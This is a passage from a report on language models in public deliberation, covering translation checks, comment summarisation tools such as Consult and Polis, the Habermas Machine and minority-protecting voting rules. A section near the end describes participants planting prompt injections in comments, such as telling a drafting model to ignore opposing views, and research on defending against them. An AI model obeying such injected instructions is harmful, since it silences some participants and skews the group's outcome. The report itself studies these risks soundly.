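| Job | Who can compare the versions | Most useful check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | The author, before posting | Tests on comments from both sides, with the originals on display | Small changes that authors overlook or like |
| Explaining | Readers see only the background that the model chose | Repeated runs with each instruction removed | A bias that no single instruction causes |
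| Translating | Only people who read both languages | Bilingual checks of a random sample | Rare errors, and small biases in one direction |

People whose comments are translated usually can't read the translation, and their readers can't read the original, so neither has reason to suspect a mistake if the translation is fluent.

Organisers could translate each translated comment back into its author's language, preferably with a different model, and ask the author whether the result matches what they meant. This would often reveal that the translation had dropped a "probably". It can also raise false alarms, because the French "sans doute" normally means "probably" but a literal translation back into English gives "without doubt".

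Bilingual checkers are more reliable but expensive. Four languages make twelve directions, so checking 50 comments in each means 600 comparisons. If one translation in ten changes the writer's view, a sample of 50 will contain five such errors on average, and almost certainly at least one. But even if all five shifted views towards the same side, chance alone would produce that result about 6 per cent of the time. Organisers would learn that the translations contain errors well before they could tell whether the errors favour one side, unless they combined the samples from all twelve directions.

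## Tests of models that group and summarise opinions

A summary can replace all the comments at once, while rewording and translation change them one at a time. Suppose the organisers of the assisted-dying process also invite the public to comment on the rule, and 5,000 people write about 50 words each. Reading them all would take one person about 17 hours, so most of the 200 participants will rely on a summary.

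### From comments to a summary

Someone has to choose the themes, assign each comment to one or more of them, measure the support for each theme, and write a description. A language model can do any of these steps, or all of them in response to a single prompt.

| Step | What someone decides | How a model's leaning could enter |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing themes | Which points count as separate | "Mention palliative care first" disappears into a broader theme called "safeguards" |
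| Assigning comments | Which themes a comment supports | A comment that makes two points goes only under the one the model recognises more readily |
| Measuring support | Whether to count comments, people or votes | Hardly at all if ordinary software counts, but easily if the model estimates |
| Writing the description | Order, wording and omissions | "Some people worry" for one camp, "many people recognise" for the other |

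Even an exact count shows only how many people raised a point, not how many agree with it. If 400 of the 5,000 comments mention palliative care, the other 4,600 people may support the idea, oppose it or never have thought of it.

The choice of themes depends heavily on the model. Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Disagree*, gave four models 1,260 public comments on a US rule about what shops that accept food-assistance benefits must stock. Each model labelled every comment's stance and main argument, using five versions of the prompt. On 150 comments that the researchers had classified themselves, all four models averaged 93 to 96 per cent accuracy on stance. However, Mistral-Medium produced an average of 137 different themes and GPT-5.4 produced 237. The models also distributed the comments across themes differently. Mistral's themes had an entropy of 5.2 bits, equivalent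 to about 36 equally common themes, while Gemini's had 6.0 bits, equivalent to 64.

Some of this difference is only in wording, because each theme was a label of one or two words and different labels can mean the same thing. But changing the model affected the labels more than changing the prompt did. On average, 13 per cent of labels were shared when the same model was given two different prompts, compared with 3 per cent for two different models. An organiser who tested only whether a model could tell supporters from opponents would not have found these differences.

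When the researchers gave the models a fixed list of 17 categories written by experts, the deepest disagreements disappeared. Najera and colleagues argue that the list suppressed these disagreements without resolving them, since a comment that makes three arguments still has to be assigned to a category. This may be acceptable for a value-setting process, because a fixed list moves the decision from the model to whoever wrote the list. However, a point that nobody foresaw will have no category, and running several models does not solve this problem. In a smaller test with 40 comments, a human annotator could revise their own labels after seeing the models' labels, and the revisions often introduced a framing that was absent from all of the models' labels.

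Better testing is unlikely to settle which method to use, so people have to decide which trade-offs they prefer. Leam (2026) reports in *AI archetypes for policy analysis* that Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle analysed 63 United Nations documents using four methods and found no technical criterion for choosing between them.

### Assigning comments with Consult

The UK government built Consult to analyse responses to public consultations. The tool proposes themes, officials edit and approve them, and a language model then assigns every response to the approved themes. In the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), 125 people reviewed the tool's work on 87,738 responses about disability benefits and employment support.

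The evaluation measures agreement with an F1 score, which combines the share of the reviewer's themes that Consult found with the share of Consult's themes that the reviewer accepted. If a reviewer chooses themes A, B and C and Consult chose only A and B, the shares are two-thirds and 1, and the score is 0.8. The table also includes two earlier consultations. The Scottish figures come from *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*.

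| Consultation | Responses that reviewers left unchanged | F1, Consult and a reviewer | F1, two reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scottish Government, cosmetic procedures | 60% | 0.76 | – |
| Independent Water Commission | 64–69% | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Disability benefits | 73% | 0.816 | 0.710 |

The Incubator takes the last row to mean that Consult is at least as good as a human process. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the reviewers saw Consult's answers and changed the ones they disagreed with, instead of sorting the responses from scratch. If two reviewers each independently notice fewer than half of Consult's mistakes and correct those properly, they will agree with Consult more often than with each other, however many mistakes it makes.

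Responses from an organised campaign give some reason to worry about this. When two people reviewed each response, Consult scored 0.46 and 0.42 against the reviewers, who scored about 0.48 against each other. In a later phase with one reviewer per response, Consult scored 0.86. Better themes may explain part of the increase, but reviewers may also have made fewer corrections.

The UK government's headline figure for the water consultation is also generous. According to *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, Consult agreed with at least one of two expert groups almost 83 per cent of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55 per cent of the time. Matching either of two answers is easier than matching one, so it is fairer to compare the 55 per cent with the 64 to 69 per cent in the table. However, if all these figures refer to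 the same responses, the two groups agreed on an answer that differed from Consult's only about 5 per cent of the time, so clear mistakes were rare.

For a value-setting process, Consult's omissions matter more than its average score. Reviewers of the disability responses added 19,047 themes and removed 6,498, so Consult missed themes much more often than it added wrong ones. When themes were ranked by how common they were, the corrections moved each one by only half a place on average. But this ranking left out themes that appeared in fewer than 5 per cent of responses to a question. If 5,000 people commented on assisted dying, the same cutoff could exclude a view held by 249 of them.

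Consult did about equally well for people with and without a disability, with scores of 0.819 and 0.815. This is a useful test of equal treatment, but it does not show whether Consult is biased towards supporters or opponents of the reforms. To test that, the Incubator would have to compare how often Consult missed each group's points.

Consult saves a lot of time compared with sorting by hand. It sorted the 50,000 water responses in about two hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results. The UK government estimates that wider use could save 75,000 days of work a year, and it plans a full rollout in 2027 (*Consult*, 2026).

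Less time is saved if people check every response. Reviewers of the disability responses took a median of 19 seconds per response. At that pace, they could check about 4,200 responses in 22 hours. If the 22 hours cover all the experts' working time, they can have checked only a sample of the 50,000. Checking all 5,000 comments on assisted dying would take about 26 hours, which is longer than reading them once. *Insights*, the Incubator's list of its evaluations, notes that officials who used its theme-finding software on 800 responses about digital inclusion still had to read them all to write the full report.

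### Grouping people by their votes

Polis, an open-source platform that governments from Finland to Taiwan have used, groups people instead of comments. Participants write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each other's. *Machine Learning for Enhancing Deliberation in Online Political Discussions and Participatory Processes* (2025) notes that the software uses only the votes. The same votes would therefore produce the same groups in any language.

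Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, describes how Polis groups people by their votes. Few people vote on every statement, so Polis fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. Each person's votes then mark a point in a space with one dimension per statement. Polis flattens this space to two dimensions, keeping the points as close as possible to their original positions. It then divides people into groups so that people are as close as possible to the centre of their group.

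These steps use no language model, but they still require choices. Filling the gaps attributes opinions to people who never expressed them, a problem that also arises when a language model predicts votes. The groups also depend on which statements people vote on. For example, seven statements might concern the law and one might concern palliative care. If agreement counts as 1 and disagreement as 0, two people who differ on all seven statements about the law but agree on palliative care have a squared distance of 7, while two who differ only on palliative care have a squared distance of 1. The groups will therefore mostly reflect opinions about the law.

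Gelauff's *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026) examined 119 Polis conversations with at least 100 participants each. The developers had limited the software to reporting between two and five groups. The organisers wrote the first statements and decided which new ones to admit. Participants had access to fewer than half of the statements. Nobody can reproduce the final groups from the published votes, because the software starts each calculation from the result of the previous one. Gelauff advises organisers to run their own analysis after voting closes.

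Grouping comments by meaning gives different results from grouping people by votes, as Polis does. A hospice nurse who wants the assistant to mention palliative care first and a patient who would resent this may both end up under "palliative care", though Polis would tend to separate them. Two people may both want the assistant to explain the law, one because adults can decide for themselves and the other because users would otherwise search worse sources. A language model can put their reasons under different themes, while Polis records only that they voted the same way.

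| | Grouping by votes | Grouping by meaning |
|---|---|---|
| What people decide | The statements, and how they vote on them | What they write |
| What fixed software decides | Missing votes, distances and groups | Little, except counting |
| What a language model may decide | Names and descriptions of the groups | Themes, assignments, names and descriptions |

Naming the groups gives a model some influence even when it has no part in forming them. It could call the people who want the law explained to any adult "Autonomy first" or "Fewer safeguards", and that choice might change the rest of the discussion. A misleading name is easy to correct because participants can compare it with the statements the group supported. Organisers can also avoid the problem by calling the groups A and B.

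### Whose views the summary covers

Researchers released the DeliberationBank dataset in October 2025, and later revised it, to test the last step, writing the description. Three thousand people in the United States each answered one of ten questions, such as whether the government should accept more refugees or how to improve tipping. Another 4,500 people wrote their own opinion on a question and then rated model-written summaries on how well each reflected their perspective, how informative and neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it. The researchers trained a small model, DeliberationJudge, to predict these ratings and used it to score summaries by 18 language models.

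The overall scores were close, ranging from 0.55 for the smallest model to 0.62 for GPT-5 mini on a scale from 0 to 1. Summary quality improved as the number of opinions rose from 10 to about 100, then levelled off.

Every model's summaries represented minority views less well than other views. For each of two questions, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions and asked people whether their view differed from that of most Americans. On tariffs, summaries scored up to 0.08 lower on representing people who said yes than on representing everyone else, a gap about as large as the difference in overall score between the best and worst models. On how AI had changed people's lives, the gap was about 0.02. When the researchers used software to pick out unusual opinions on all ten questions, the average gap was 0.036, compared with 0.001 for opinions picked at random.

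Some gap in how well people feel represented is hard to avoid in a short summary. If a summary gives a tenth of its space to a view that a tenth of people hold, those people will probably feel less well represented than the majority. The finding alone is not evidence of directional bias, but it can have the same effect when the rarer views are mostly on one side. In the assisted-dying process, the few people who want the assistant to decline would be less well represented in every summary, whichever model wrote it.

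The researchers asked only for an overall summary, so more careful instructions might help. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) describes earlier work in which models estimated how common each opinion was before writing. This improved coverage of minority opinions in larger models but was less reliable in smaller ones.

The order of the comments seems to matter less. The DeliberationBank paper lists order effects as a known risk of model-written summaries, but its test found no consistent pattern. GPT-5 mini and a Qwen model represented comments near the start of a long list about as well as those near the end. The test covered only two models and two questions, but organisers can easily shuffle the comments and run the summary again.

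A summary can also cover every position while losing the reasons people gave. When models wrote comments on proposed US regulations for *DOCKET* (2026), 60 per cent of their claims were about procedure, compared with 16 per cent of people's own claims. Claims from personal experience fell to 0.8 per cent. *DOCKET* warns that a summarising tool with the same tendency would give officials what "the median lawyer would have said". It tested models that wrote comments, and a model given real comments to summarise may do better. Still, such a tool would be likely to drop a contribution like a participant's account of her father's last month.

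### Using a model to check the summary

Organisers who can't read 5,000 comments may want a second model to check whether the summary is fair. DeliberationBank offers little support for relying on one. GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated summaries after seeing three or five examples of human ratings. The 24 correlations between the models' ratings and people's ranged from 0.09 to 0.42, and only one was above 0.4. The models did worst at judging how informative people would find a summary.

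DeliberationJudge did better, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.50, but a correlation of 0.50 accounts for only a quarter of the variation in people's ratings. On two new topics, school phone bans and flexible work, its rank correlation fell from 0.47 to 0.20 for how well a summary reflected someone's perspective, and from 0.44 to 0.05 for informativeness. Organisers could not rely on it to judge summaries of opinions on assisted dying without first collecting people's ratings on that subject.

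This also limits the findings about minorities, because they rest on DeliberationJudge's predictions rather than direct ratings. Averages over hundreds of opinions can be informative even when individual predictions are poor, but not if the judge makes different mistakes about unusual opinions. The judge's ranking of five models on how well they represented opinions had a correlation of 0.60 with people's ranking. Two random rankings of five items would agree at least that well about one time in six.

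### Does a summary have to be reproducible?

Grossi has a more basic objection, which would apply even to an accurate summary. Grossi argues that democratic decisions should be transparent, meaning that people can easily repeat the steps that led to them. In practice, nobody can do this for a large language model, even if they have its random settings, because the computation involves too many hidden parameters. Organisers therefore can't justify the output to a participant who questions it, and the process loses legitimacy, at least when the stakes are high. Grossi accepts that language models can be extremely useful for tasks such as translation, but would generally prefer a simpler algorithm even if its results were somewhat worse.

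One such algorithm uses people's votes to choose a few of the statements they wrote. Suppose the organisers have room for three statements, and that of the 200 participants, 120 approve of statements A, B and C, 50 approve only of D, and 30 approve only of E. One rule counts how many people approve of at least one chosen statement. Another, harmonic scoring, gives each person 1 point for the first chosen statement they approve of, 1/2 for the second and 1/3 for the third.

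| Statements chosen | People who approve of at least one | Harmonic score |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 120 | 220 |
| A, B, D | 170 | **230** |
| A, D, E | **200** | 200 |

The first rule gives all three camps a statement, while harmonic scoring gives the majority two and the smallest camp none. Organisers still have to decide which rule is fairer, but anyone can check the arithmetic, and every word comes from a participant. People may also prefer the results. Gelauff cites a randomised trial in which people felt better represented by a summary from a voting-based method of this general type than by one from Polis.

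Polis does not fully meet Grossi's demanding standard either, since nobody can reproduce its groups from the published votes. The standard may also be stricter than necessary. A participant can check whether comment 143 belongs under "safeguards" by reading the comment, without following the model's computation. But a reader can find what a summary leaves out only by going back to the comments.

The usual reply to Grossi is that human summarisers are selective too, and nobody can reproduce the steps they took in their heads. Scottish officials valued Consult partly because it gave individual analysts fewer chances to "project their own preconceived ideas", according to Think Digital Partners' *Scottish Government debuts AI in public consultations* (2025). Beth Simone Noveck writes in Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* that governments now receive more information than any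 person could absorb, although every way of compressing it determines what becomes visible. If nobody would otherwise read the comments, an imperfect summary is better.

This reply works against the view that human summaries are neutral, but it doesn't remove the concern about circularity, because a single model's preconceptions affect every comment and can carry over into the next model. People can also question a human analyst about a choice.

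Participants can sometimes read every comment by dividing them up. If each of the 200 participants reads 25 different comments, which takes about five minutes, together they cover all 5,000. They could then report any point that the summary leaves out. This would not work for a million comments, but a random sample would still help. A person who reads 60 random comments has a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one that expresses a view held by 5 per cent of the commenters.

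### Facilitation or drafting?

Grouping people by their votes counts as facilitation. So does sorting comments into themes that people have approved, as long as readers can easily trace each theme back to the original comments. Choosing the themes and writing the description are closer to drafting, and how close depends on how the text is used.

A summary that guides discussion can be wrong without doing lasting harm, because people can object and carry on. Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?* (2026) describes Dembrane, which transcribes small-group conversations and can analyse them while everyone is still in the room, so participants can challenge the result. This is a reasonable use of a model under the proposed restriction. Like the recaps in live discussions, the analysis can still steer a group that has little time to object.

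A summary becomes a draft when people vote on its sentences, but it can have similar power without a vote if it becomes the official record. Najera and colleagues explain that in US rulemaking, the public's comments and the agency's responses form the record that must support the final rule. Such records are selective even when people read everything. The UK government's *Digital Inclusion Action Plan* acknowledges that its summary of 800 responses does not include every point, although officials reviewed each response manually and with AI tools.

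In the assisted-dying process, the developer might use the summary to decide what an ambiguous clause in the rule means. The model's description, which nobody had voted on, would then shape the next assistant's training. People should write such a summary, or at least approve it line by line after reading the comments. The organisers should also keep the comments, so that the next group doesn't have to rely on what last year's model wrote.

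## Experiments with models that draft and rank group statements

If organisers restrict the model to facilitation, the 200 participants have to write the assisted-dying rule and choose between versions themselves. How much they lose depends on how much better a model would do those two jobs. Most of the evidence comes from the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind built on a language model from 2022. Current models write far better, so its results are only a starting point for estimating the loss.

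### From written opinions to a group statement

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested the machine with 5,734 people in the UK. Groups of up to five considered a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Members never spoke to each other. Each wrote a short opinion, and the group then arrived at a statement in six steps.

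1. A drafting model reads all the opinions and writes 16 candidate statements.
2. A second model, the reward model, predicts how much each person would agree with each candidate, based on that person's opinion. The predictions give a ranking of the candidates for each person.
3. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner.
4. The machine repeats this until it has four winners. The members rank these four themselves, and the same voting rule picks one.
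5. Each member writes a critique of the chosen statement. The drafting model uses the critiques to write revised candidates, and the machine and the members choose among these in the same way.
6. The members choose between the original statement and the revised one.

According to *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation*, the whole procedure took about 15 minutes per question.

The voting rule is the Schulze method, which compares candidates two at a time. A candidate that beats every other wins. If the results form a cycle, the method uses the strongest chain of victories.

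*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) points out that voting happens on two levels, with a model voting on the first and people voting on the second. With four batches of 16 drafts, the members see only four of the 64, and predicted votes remove the other 60 before anyone reads them. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) notes that at this stage the model infers people's preferences instead of asking for them.

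### A small lead over untrained drafters

People preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's in 56 per cent of cases, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Lessons learned*. They also rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased. If the 200 participants split the same way over two versions of the assisted-dying rule, 112 would prefer the model's version and 88 the person's.

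The model only narrowly beat the human mediators, who were untrained people from the same pool as the participants. They took several minutes to write a statement, while the model took seconds and could keep the best of 16 versions, which no person could write in a few minutes. A professional mediator might have closed the gap, but a current model might widen it. The groups were also small enough for one person to read every opinion carefully. With 200 opinions, a human drafter would need hours, while the model would still need very little time.

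Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) tested an earlier version of the machine in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*. In 41 per cent of the rounds where a group had started on different sides of a question, at least one of the model's statements won some agreement from every member. People also preferred their favourite model statement to their favourite opinion by another member 65 per cent of the time. That comparison favours the model, because the members had written their opinions to state their own views, not to find a compromise.

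### Less division, and more weight for minorities

Groups that used the Habermas Machine were less divided afterwards than before. *Lessons learned* reports that disagreement did not fall without mediation, and *Habermas Machine*, an online explainer of the study, describes the comparison group as people who were only exposed to one another's opinions. Reading other people's views was therefore not enough to reduce division. The explainer also reports that human mediators increased agreement about as much as the machine did, so a group that wrote its own statement instead of having the machine draft it might lose little of this benefit.

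The shifts were modest. According to The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine* (2025), Tessler told an audience member who asked about polarised subjects such as Brexit that opinions on deeply entrenched issues had hardly moved. Tessler also called the procedure "minimally deliberative", since people wrote to a machine and never met. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts the statistics but argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of deliberation, which this design leaves out.

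Tessler and colleagues repeated the experiment with 200 people who matched the UK population, and found that on certain topics separate groups shifted their views in the same direction. The same good arguments may have persuaded all of them, but a directional bias in the model would also produce this pattern, because one model served every group. The researchers therefore tested whether bias in the statements predicted how people's beliefs changed, and found no statistical relationship. This result is reassuring for these questions and this model, though the test could have missed a small effect.

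To measure how much weight minorities had, the researchers turned every text into an embedding and estimated which mixture of the members' opinions best predicted the winning statement. In the first round, minorities' weight was roughly proportional to their numbers, so a lone dissenter in a group of five would have about a fifth. Their weight increased after the critiques, perhaps because dissenters had more to criticise. Participants' own ratings were less favourable to the machine. They thought its statements represented the majority better than the human ones did, but their ratings for the minority did not differ significantly.

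The model also seems to respond to the particular people in the group. Bakker and colleagues sometimes left one or two people's opinions out of the model's input without telling anyone. Those people agreed with the resulting statement 0.47 points less on a seven-point scale, although they rated its quality about as highly. A model that wrote the same agreeable text for everybody would not have caused this difference. However, a statement can respond to everyone's opinion and still lean slightly to one side.

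### Does the gain come from writing or from choosing?

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* reports that the simulated election contributed most to the Habermas Machine's high endorsement, based on an ablation, which removes one part of a system and measures how much worse the rest performs. If so, much of the machine's success came from writing many drafts and discarding most of them, and a group could do the discarding itself.

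The earlier version points the other way. Bakker and colleagues compared statements from three systems.

| System | How it produces a statement | Improvement over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted model | Writes one statement after seeing three examples | – |
| Fine-tuned model | Writes one statement after training on statements that people rated highly | 0.40 |
| Full system | Writes 16 statements, and a reward model picks one | 0.12 |

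These figures are coefficients from a logistic regression on people's agreement. They mean that the better drafter raised the odds of a higher rating by about 49 per cent, and the selection step raised them by about 13 per cent. In 2022, the quality of the drafting mattered more than the choice between drafts. But the better drafter had learned from human ratings, so part of its advantage came from people's judgement.

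The two findings can both be right. The later system had a new reward model, trained on people's rankings, and used the Schulze method, whereas the earlier one added up predicted scores. Better predictions make selection more valuable, and once a drafter is good enough, improving it further may help less. An organiser with a current model can't assume that either result still holds, but can easily repeat the ablation with a ballot that mixes statements from the full system with statements produced without the simulated election.

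Tessler and colleagues ran some sessions this way. In one, described in the explainer, the question was whether voting should be compulsory. The full system's statement won the first vote. It was mainly against compulsion and proposed that the government encourage turnout by other means, an idea no participant had raised. After the critiques, the winning statement came from the fine-tuned model without a simulated election, and the revised candidates were all very similar to the earlier winner.

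A good human mediator would probably have suggested the same compromise, and people were free to reject it. Still, the model clearly added content to the text that a group endorses. If the 200 were deciding about assisted dying, the model might propose that the assistant first ask users whether they want information about the law. This could well be the best idea of the three weekends, but it would have come from the model that the rule is supposed to govern.

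### What real votes could supply

If the true popularity of drafts is normally distributed, the best of four drafts is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 16 is 1.77 above. A model that chooses among 16 drafts by predicted popularity gets only part of this gain, on average 1.77 standard deviations multiplied by the correlation between predicted and true popularity.

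| Who chooses | Number of drafts | Average gain, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4 | 1.03 |
| People | 16 | 1.77 |
| Model, correlation 0.8 | 16 | 1.41 |
| Model, correlation 0.5 | 16 | 0.88 |
| Model, correlation 0.3 | 16 | 0.53 |

People who vote on four drafts therefore do better than a model that chooses among 16, unless the model's predictions correlate with true popularity at about 0.58 or more. This illustration assumes that people read the drafts properly. The Habermas Machine gets both gains, since it uses predictions to narrow the drafts to four and people then vote on those.

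Reading a one-page rule takes a little over a minute, so each participant would need about 20 minutes to read 16 drafts and well over an hour to read 64. If the 200 participants instead split the 64 drafts and read four each, every draft would have 12 or 13 readers, which is enough to discard the weakest. If each participant then read four of the best eight, every remaining draft would have 100 readers, and its measured approval would typically be within 5 percentage points of the true figure. Each participant would read for about ten minutes across the two votes.

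*Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) describes Psi, a platform that works on a similar principle. Small groups discuss different proposals and vote on them, and the proposals with the most votes go on to the next round, until all the groups are discussing the same few. This takes longer than a simulated election, but people give their reasons along the way, which are not part of a reward model's input.

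Real votes might close the gap between human and machine drafts. On a simple model of people's ratings, a preference of 56 to 44 corresponds to a difference of about 0.21 standard deviations. Suppose that four participants each write a version of the rule and the group picks the best. If the members' shared view of quality explains at least 5 per cent of the variation in their ratings, and personal taste explains the rest, picking the best draft raises the average rating by more than 0.21 standard deviations. A stronger drafting model would have a larger lead, so we can't conclude from this calculation that people would win today. But an organiser who compares a model with a single human drafter will overestimate how much quality is lost under the restriction.

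### A model that drafts between rounds

*Beyond Moderation* describes Dynamic Deliberation, a Stanford team's experiment in which people did all the voting. Between rounds of online discussion about a political question, a model wrote consensus statements and participants voted on them. The model then proposed focal points for the next round to refine and extend any emerging agreement.

Participants preferred the resulting conversations and outcomes, which were also more nuanced. The effects were strongest among people who started with the most extreme views. This is encouraging for discussions of assisted dying, where a few participants want the assistant to decline altogether and might otherwise give up on the process. Jiaxin Pei, a member of the team, told The Stanford Daily that the final petitions were overwhelmingly positive (*HAI’s Digital Economy Lab launches deliberation platform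 in DC*, 2025).

It is harder to tell which part of the design helped, because the model both drafted statements and set the topics. People may have benefited mainly from having a specific question to discuss, which a mediator restricted to facilitation could still ask. To separate the effects, the team would need some groups in which the model sets the topics but people write the statements.

The vote protects participants from a bad statement more than from a bad focal point. They could reject a statement that misrepresented them, but if the model had directed the next round towards legal safeguards and away from palliative care, the votes would have looked normal. Pei describes the whole arrangement as "AI facilitation", a term that is easily extended to include drafting. Pei, Enríquez and Pentland, who all work on the platform, later proposed that AI should facilitate deliberation without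 drawing conclusions for people.

### Can a voting rule protect a minority?

Chooi and colleagues think the Schulze method is the wrong rule for finding common ground, because a slight majority can override everyone else. The finding that minorities had a fair influence holds only on average, and Chooi and colleagues want fair influence guaranteed for every group.

They give the example of a model that writes 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. If people regard the neutral statements as interchangeable and a slight majority prefers the insult, the insult wins. The Schulze method treats the 99 as copies of a single candidate, which normally stops anyone from gaining an advantage by entering near-duplicates.

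Their alternative is the proportional veto core, which the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. It gives every group of voters the power to block a share of the drafts that matches the group's size. A group that makes up a fraction t of the voters blocks draft a if all its members prefer every draft in some set to a, and that set contains more than a fraction 1 − t of all the drafts. The core contains every draft that no group can block.

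Suppose the 200 participants rank ten drafts of the assisted-dying rule, one of which doesn't mention palliative care. If 110 participants rank that draft first and the other 90 rank it last, it wins under majority rule. Under the veto rule, the 90 are 45 per cent of the voters, so they can block it if they prefer more than 55 per cent of the drafts to it. They prefer all nine others, or 90 per cent, so they block it. Any 21 participants could block a draft that they all ranked last, but 20 could not.

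A language model can produce a practically endless number of drafts, so Chooi and colleagues measure the size of a set of drafts by how likely the model is to produce one of them. They also allow a margin of error, ε, so a group needs a set larger than 1 − t + ε to block a draft. They measure how well a draft represents common ground by the smallest ε at which no group can block it, with zero as the best score. They prove that an algorithm can find a draft within any chosen margin by sampling drafts and asking people which ones they like least. Halving the margin takes roughly four times as many drafts and answers, and no algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

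This guarantee constrains the choice but leaves the drafting model with considerable power. Suppose eight of the ten drafts omit palliative care and two include it. The 90 prefer those two, but two drafts are only 20 per cent of the total, so they can't block the others merely for omitting it. Had the model included the clause in six drafts, they could have blocked every draft without it. The mix of drafts the model produces therefore determines how much a minority can veto. Chooi and colleagues recognise that the source of the drafts has to be broadly acceptable to the voters. They suggest using a model that has not yet been trained as an assistant, since such models seem more politically moderate, or one that answers from the perspective of randomly chosen voters. Organisers who want to avoid the problem could ask randomly chosen participants to write the drafts.

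Chooi and colleagues tested several methods on preferences that ChatGPT simulated for invented people. The Schulze method sometimes chose statements that a large group would have blocked. Asking a language model to write a common-ground statement directly worked well, but it did significantly worse than their algorithm when the model did not fit the population. Because a model also simulated the voters, the results are better evidence about the methods than about how real people would vote.

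### Several statements instead of one

As Chooi and colleagues explain, generative social choice, a framework by Fish and colleagues, is meant to find a set of statements that together represent the population, so that a minority can have a statement of its own. It uses a model to write new statements that would appeal as much as possible to certain people, and to estimate how much a given person would approve of a given statement.

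With 200 people and four statements, for example, any 50 people who share a view should be entitled to a statement. A simple procedure would have the model write a statement that 50 of the people would strongly support, set those 50 aside as represented, and repeat with the remaining 150. If the predictions of support are accurate, no group of 50 with a common view is left without a statement.

If the model's predictions are wrong, the guarantee fails without any visible sign. Suppose the model predicts that 50 people will support a statement about safeguards, but 20 of them think it far too weak. The procedure has already set all 50 aside, so it never looks for a better statement for those 20. Asking people to rate the statement before the procedure moves on would reveal the mistake. The model would then go back to drafting statements without judging them, but this would require one short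 questionnaire per statement.

A set of statements helps describe what a group thinks, but the developer needs a single rule, and somebody still has to combine the four statements into one page.

### How well models predict votes

Better predictions would strengthen the case for using a model as a judge. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) tested predictions with data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Volunteers had compared pairs of policies from a list of 67 drawn from the two main candidates' programmes. Gudiño-Rosero fine-tuned six models on some of the answers and had them predict the rest. The predictions were more accurate than those made by assuming that left-wing people always choose Lula's policies and right-wing people always choose Bolsonaro's.

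Party loyalty is an easy baseline to beat, though the models were small or old by current standards. A more useful result for organisers is that adding predicted answers to those from a random sample of people gave a better estimate of what everyone wanted than the sample alone. Predictions can therefore supplement real votes even if they are too inaccurate to replace them.

Choosing between drafts of one rule is different from choosing between rival policies. A person's politics may indicate which of two tax policies they would prefer. But two drafts of a rule about assisted dying might differ only in whether the assistant "should" or "may" mention palliative care, and a short opinion may contain no clue about which wording the person would prefer.

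General-purpose models are not necessarily good at this task. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* reports that the machine's small reward model, fine-tuned on people's rankings, predicted preferences better than a much larger model that Tessler and colleagues used without such training. The comparison is from 2024, and newer models may do better. Organisers would need some real rankings on assisted dying to check this, and to check DeliberationJudge's ratings of summaries.

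A model's average accuracy in predicting preferences can hide serious inequality between participants. Suppose 150 participants write in languages that the model handles well, and prefer draft B to draft A by 78 to 72. The other 50 write in a language that it handles badly, and prefer A by 35 to 15. With real votes, A wins by 107 to 93. If the model's predictions for the 50 are no better than coin tosses, they divide about 25 to 25, and B wins by about 103 to 97. The model isn't biased toward either draft, but its errors in effect deprive a quarter of the group of their votes.

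One remedy in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* is to show people the rankings the model predicted for them and let them correct them. Most participants will not check 16 positions, but they could check the top and bottom two. The model could also ask a question when it is unsure how someone would vote.

When a model ranks a list of drafts, their order may affect the result. The reward model that Bakker and colleagues built could not have this bias, because it scored one statement at a time against one person's opinion. Organisers who use an ordinary chatbot as the judge can shuffle the list and check whether the winner changes.

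A model may also favour text that resembles its own. This makes little difference when the model wrote all the candidates, but it could matter a lot if four drafts by participants compete with twelve by the model. To test for this bias, organisers could have the model rewrite the participants' drafts without changing their content, then check whether predicted support rises while people's actual votes stay the same. The comparison with real votes is essential because people may also prefer the smoother versions.

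### Participants who write for the model

Participants could also manipulate a model that drafts or judges by adding an instruction to a comment, such as telling the model to ignore opposing views. Gudiño-Rosero studied these attacks, called prompt injections, with data from a deliberative experiment in the UK in 2023. An attack can amplify one viewpoint, suppress another or redirect the consensus, and its success depends on how evenly opinion is divided and on the rhetoric used. Gudiño-Rosero's proposed defence combines detecting injections, converting opinions into a structured form and training the model to resist attacks.

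This steering comes from a participant rather than from the model's own leanings. It is still a drawback of letting a model draft, because a human drafter who read "ignore everyone who mentions hospices" would not obey. Having people vote on the finished text offers some protection, but it helps least when opinion is evenly divided, because a small change in the text may then be enough to win.

### Four ways to divide the two jobs

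| Who drafts and who judges | Example | Main benefit | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| People draft and judge | Psi | People can trace every word and vote to a person | It takes time, and fluent writers may dominate |
| A model drafts, people judge | Dynamic Deliberation | Quick drafts that draw on many opinions | All the drafts may lean the same way |
| People draft, a model judges | Remesh | People's own words, with little to read | Wrong predictions may bury a popular draft |
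| A model drafts and judges | The simulated election in the Habermas Machine | The system compares many drafts in seconds | The same leaning may affect the drafts and the predictions |

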